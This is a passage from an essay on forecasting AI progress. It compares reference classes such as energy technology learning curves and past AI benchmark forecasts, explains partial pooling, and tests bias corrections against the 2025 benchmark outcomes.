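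These results amount to only a few independent cases. Meng and colleagues think new policies and changes in the energy market probably sped up progress across the whole sector. One of them, Laura Diaz Anadon, warned that the findings cover a single period and a group of related technologies.

The 2022 superforecasters erred in the opposite direction on green hydrogen and direct air capture. Both industries were young, so perhaps forecasters expect too much of technologies without a long record of improvement and too little of those with one. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from looking back at a handful of results, and other explanations could also fit them. Frontier Economics' *Low carbon technology cost evolutions*, for example, emphasises size. Companies install solar panels in small units and improve them as they go, while a nuclear plant is a large one-off investment with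 its own design.

The class also has a selection problem. Nagy and colleagues could include a technology only if someone had recorded its cost and production in consistent units for at least ten years. Technologies that never reached the market leave no such data. The class is therefore suitable for estimating how quickly an established technology will improve, but not whether a new one will work.

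Some AI forecasts fit this class better than others. The price of computation has a long record, but most AI benchmarks last only a few years before the best models approach the maximum score. METR's time-horizon series starts in 2019, and METR has since revised its tasks. Forecasters can extend the trend, but they have to decide which part of it to use.

Forecasters face the same choice with rockets. *From Sputnik to Starship* finds that launch costs follow Wright's law closely, but that since around 2010 they have fallen more with each doubling of cumulative output. Its central forecast therefore assumes that the payload sent into orbit will keep growing at its average rate since 2010, and it also tries 30-year and 10-year averages. For AI, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened its estimate of how long METR's time horizon takes to double. Daniel Kokotajlo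 lowered his median from 5.5 months to 4, and his colleague Eli Lifland lowered his to 4.5. Over two years, a doubling time of 5.5 months multiplies the horizon by 21, and one of 4 months by 64.

A trend can't continue at the same rate forever, either. If battery production grew 60% a year until 2050, Wright's law would put the price at about 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. The paper's projection is $27, which requires only about four more doublings of production, so growth would have to slow a great deal.

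Forecasters sometimes have to estimate progress before there is a trend to extend. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which researchers ask experts how complex a design is and how much it must be adapted for each customer, instead of asking them for future costs. The researchers then look up how quickly costs fell for technologies with similar ratings. When they tried this on wind and two kinds of solar power, between 83% and 100% of the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs. An equivalent for AI would need a list of task traits that predict how quickly systems improve, such as whether a computer can check the results.

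For an AI milestone on an established trend, this class supports starting from the trend and adjusting modestly towards faster progress. It doesn't establish how large the adjustment should be, because the energy studies report errors in cost rather than time ratios.

### Dividing forecasts by milestone

A forecaster can also compare capability milestones only with other capability milestones, and deployment milestones only with other deployment milestones. Each kind has evidence from AI and from other technologies:

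| Milestone | AI since 2012 | Other technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Test scores underpredicted in 2021 and 2022, with errors in both directions for 2025 | Bold inventions often overpredicted, computing forecasts mostly successful |
| Deployment | Driverless cars overpredicted, AI companies' revenue underpredicted | Direct air capture overpredicted, renewable energy underpredicted |

This division helps most with forecasts of test scores, where it rules out any large move to later dates. It helps less with deployment. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* argues that energy models systematically underestimated how quickly renewables would spread, contrary to the common assumption that use always lags behind forecasts.

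The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has said that AI models become more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the slower rate people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thinks the survey on 2025 largely supports him, with revenue as a possible exception. Revenue is an imperfect measure of usefulness, since a company can pay for AI long before reorganising its work around it. Only 58% of the forecasters' 80% ranges for revenue contained the actual figure, so they should have used wider ranges as well as higher medians.

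A long forecast may include both kinds of milestone. Suppose someone expects AI to be able to do a job in three years, and half of employers to use it five years after that. If the right ratio is 0.8 for the first stage and 1.5 for the second, the total wait rises from eight years to 9.9. Applying the Olympiad ratio of 0.375 to the whole wait would give three years, less than the five the forecaster expected for adoption alone. The stages can overlap, though, because employers often start using a tool before it can do the entire job.

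Some capability milestones, such as automating AI research, aren't test scores. RE-Bench tests AI systems on tidy machine-learning problems with quick feedback, while real AI research involves many tasks at once and millions of lines of code. Epoch AI therefore warns that a high score doesn't mean AI can automate research. Forecasters can agree about future scores and still disagree by decades about when AI will do most jobs. Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had a median date for AGI of around 2031, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued that it will take several more decades. Much of their disagreement is about how much benchmarks show, which the record of past benchmark forecasts can't settle.

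### Choosing a class to suit the answer

With so many defensible classes available, people can pick the one that gives the answer they already favour. Kokotajlo thinks the phrase "the outside view" makes this easier. The phrase originally meant reference class forecasting, but he noticed people using it for trend extrapolation, trust in experts, averages of several methods, and suspicion of anything that sounds like science fiction. When he listed what people called the outside view and what they called the inside view, Cotra's model of transformative AI was on both lists.

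Kokotajlo's main worry is that people will trust these other methods because reference classes have a good reputation. A forecaster may say that technology usually takes longer than people expect and double the predicted wait, without checking any data on how much longer it takes. They may also ignore biases in the other direction. Kahneman's method was supposed to replace this kind of guess with statistics. Kokotajlo recommends dropping the phrase "outside view" and naming the method, so that others can ask which reference class the forecaster used and why.

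Yudkowsky doubted that this would help. He expected people to keep choosing whichever class gave the answer they wanted, call the result reference class forecasting, and accuse their opponents of relying on the inside view. He proposed that if the new case differs from the cases in the class more than those cases differ from one another, the forecaster is drawing an analogy, and the experimental evidence for the outside view doesn't apply. In those experiments, the new case resembled the old ones, as with this year's Christmas shopping and last year's.

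By Yudkowsky's test, comparing a forecast of transformative AI with AI test scores is only an analogy, because the scores are much alike and the forecast differs from them more than they differ from one another. The general technology record includes weapons, medicines and spacecraft, so almost any new technology passes the test. But a class can pass simply by being so varied that its average is a poor guide to any one member. Another reader objected that an analogy and a true reference class differ only in degree, since even expecting this year to resemble the last ten takes judgement.

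*Model combination and adjustment* (Muehlhauser, 2013) recommends making a first estimate from several models and reference classes, then adjusting it for what is known about the particular case. If forecasters publish the classes and their weights, a critic can change one weight and see how much the estimate changes. Forecasters could still choose weights to suit a conclusion, but this is harder if they fix the weights before calculating the result or use a rule to set them.

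### Partial pooling

One such rule is partial pooling, which draws a narrow class's average towards a broader class's average, more strongly when the narrow class has few cases. The narrow class gets this weight:

weight = *t*² ÷ (*t*² + *s*² ÷ *n*)

Here *t* is the spread between the averages of different classes, *s* is the spread of cases within one class, and *n* is the effective number of independent cases in the narrow class. The term *s*² ÷ *n* measures how far the narrow average could be off by chance. The narrow class therefore gets more weight when classes really differ, when its own cases agree, or when it has many of them. The broad class gets the rest of the weight:

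ln(pooled ratio) = weight × ln(narrow ratio) + (1 − weight) × ln(broad ratio)

This has the same form as Kahneman and Tversky's rule for forecasting book sales, with the weight in place of *r*.

Take the earlier ratios of 0.375 for the deep-learning record and 1.5 for the general record, and suppose that *t* is 0.5 and *s* is 0.8 on the log scale. A typical class average then differs from the overall average by a factor of about 1.6, and a typical case differs from its class average by a factor of about 2.2. An eight-year forecast changes as follows:

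| Independent AI cases (*n*) | Weight on the deep-learning record | Pooled ratio | Corrected wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 1.02 | 8.1 years |
| 2 | 44% | 0.82 | 6.5 years |
| 4 | 61% | 0.64 | 5.2 years |
| 10 | 80% | 0.50 | 4.0 years |

With one case, the weight almost equals the break-even weight, so the two corrections nearly cancel. That row is also the most realistic for this ratio, because 0.375 comes from a single event, the Olympiad. The lower rows apply only if other AI forecasts turn out to have the same average ratio.

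The effective number of independent cases is hard to know because AI results depend on one another. The 13 test results probably count as only two to four. If they had averaged a ratio of 0.375, the corrected wait would be between 5.2 and 6.5 years. The 13 would count as ten independent cases only if the correlation between them were below 0.03, which is hard to believe because the same few companies produced nearly all of them.

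To measure the correlation between errors on different tests, a researcher needs forecasts from many separate periods, but the scored AI forecasts come from only three or four rounds. More benchmarks from the same year would barely help. Asking more people about the same event doesn't add an independent outcome either. For example, the same gold medal surprised both the superforecasters and the domain experts in the 2022 tournament.

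The other two numbers are also uncertain. Nagy and colleagues could estimate how much technologies differ because they had 62 of them. They treated each technology's errors as a random departure from the average for all technologies, so they could describe the differences with three numbers instead of 124. The differences between technologies were about as large as the average error and roughly ten times larger than the differences between formulas, so the technology mattered much more than the formula for predicting the size of an error.

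Nobody has comparable estimates for the dates people forecast, and the result is sensitive to them. With two independent cases, raising *t* from 0.5 to 1 shortens the corrected wait from 6.5 years to 4.2, while lowering it to 0.25 lengthens the wait to 9.6 years and reverses the direction of the correction.

Partial pooling also assumes that the narrow class is like a random draw from the broad one. People single out AI forecasts partly because the misses were so striking, so their average error probably looks larger than it should. The forecaster also still has to choose the broad class. Suppose technologies with steady trends have an average ratio of 0.9, a mild underprediction. Pooling one AI case towards 0.9 turns a forecast of eight years into 5.6, while pooling it towards 1.5 leaves the forecast almost unchanged.

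### A test on the forecasts for 2025

Shifting the survey forecasts made at the end of 2024 by the full size of the 2021 MATH miss overcorrected them. A shift averaged over several early forecasts is smaller and might have worked better.

The MATH forecast missed by 1.9 in log-odds and the superforecasters' MMLU forecast missed by 0.5, an average of 1.2. Counting Steinhardt's two close forecasts from 2022 as zero errors halves the average to 0.6. Partial pooling might then move it halfway to zero, giving 0.3. Including the 2022 tournament would probably raise these figures, but its published results are probabilities of reaching a score, not expected scores.

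The table applies the three corrections to the survey's medians. RE-Bench scores are not percentages, so the calculation converts them to shares of 1.82, the maximum score that Epoch AI estimates from the benchmark's seven tasks.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Shift of +0.3 | Shift of +0.6 | Shift of +1.2 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.23 | 1.34 | 1.52 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 91% | 93% | 96% | 80.9% |
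| Cybench | 62% | 69% | 75% | 84% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 67% | 73% | 83% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 47% | 55% | 69% | 40.7% |
| Average error, in percentage points | 8.4 | 8.1 | 9.1 | 15.6 | |

The smallest correction would have barely changed the average error, and the largest would have nearly doubled it. All three would have improved the forecasts for Cybench and OSWorld, though the largest would have helped only slightly on OSWorld. But they would have worsened the forecasts for RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath.

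On SWE-bench Verified, forecasters needed a downward correction. A shift of +0.6 would have raised the survey's median to 93%, even though the models that Epoch AI had tested could together solve only 87% of the problems. *AI 2027* also forecast too high a score. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that it predicted 85% by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%.

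Cybench is the strongest evidence for a correction, but much of that miss seems to come from a starting score that was too low. The survey's organisers gave the best existing score as 35%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* explains that they didn't know the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1 model. Raising the forecast by the log-odds difference between those two scores gives 71%, which closes nearly half the gap without any correction for bias.

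The starting score for FrontierMath, by contrast, was too high. It was OpenAI's figure for o3, which was higher than the 18.7% the model scored in Epoch AI's tests, and the survey used Epoch AI's tests to settle the question. Forecasters who had started from the lower figure might have expected a lower final score, and a small upward correction would then have helped them. In May 2025, the analyst who wrote up the survey for Epoch AI expected a score clearly above 50% by the end of the year, which was too high. He now thinks he read too much into o3's sudden jump.

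Two of the outcomes are also uncertain. OSWorld's developers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and Epoch AI first recorded the year's best score as 66.3% before raising it to 72.6%. A shift of +0.3 would have been about right for the first figure, and +0.6 for the second. The RE-Bench result comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI thinks newer models from Anthropic or OpenAI might have scored higher, in which case the forecast was too low.

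These five results come from the same year and largely the same models, so they can't show that forecasters have stopped underpredicting. Within months, the AI Futures Project reported that AI agents were improving at coding faster than it had expected, and Cotra concluded on Planned Obsolescence that her latest forecasts were too low. A forecaster who had dropped the correction because of the 2025 results would have had nothing to offset these underpredictions.
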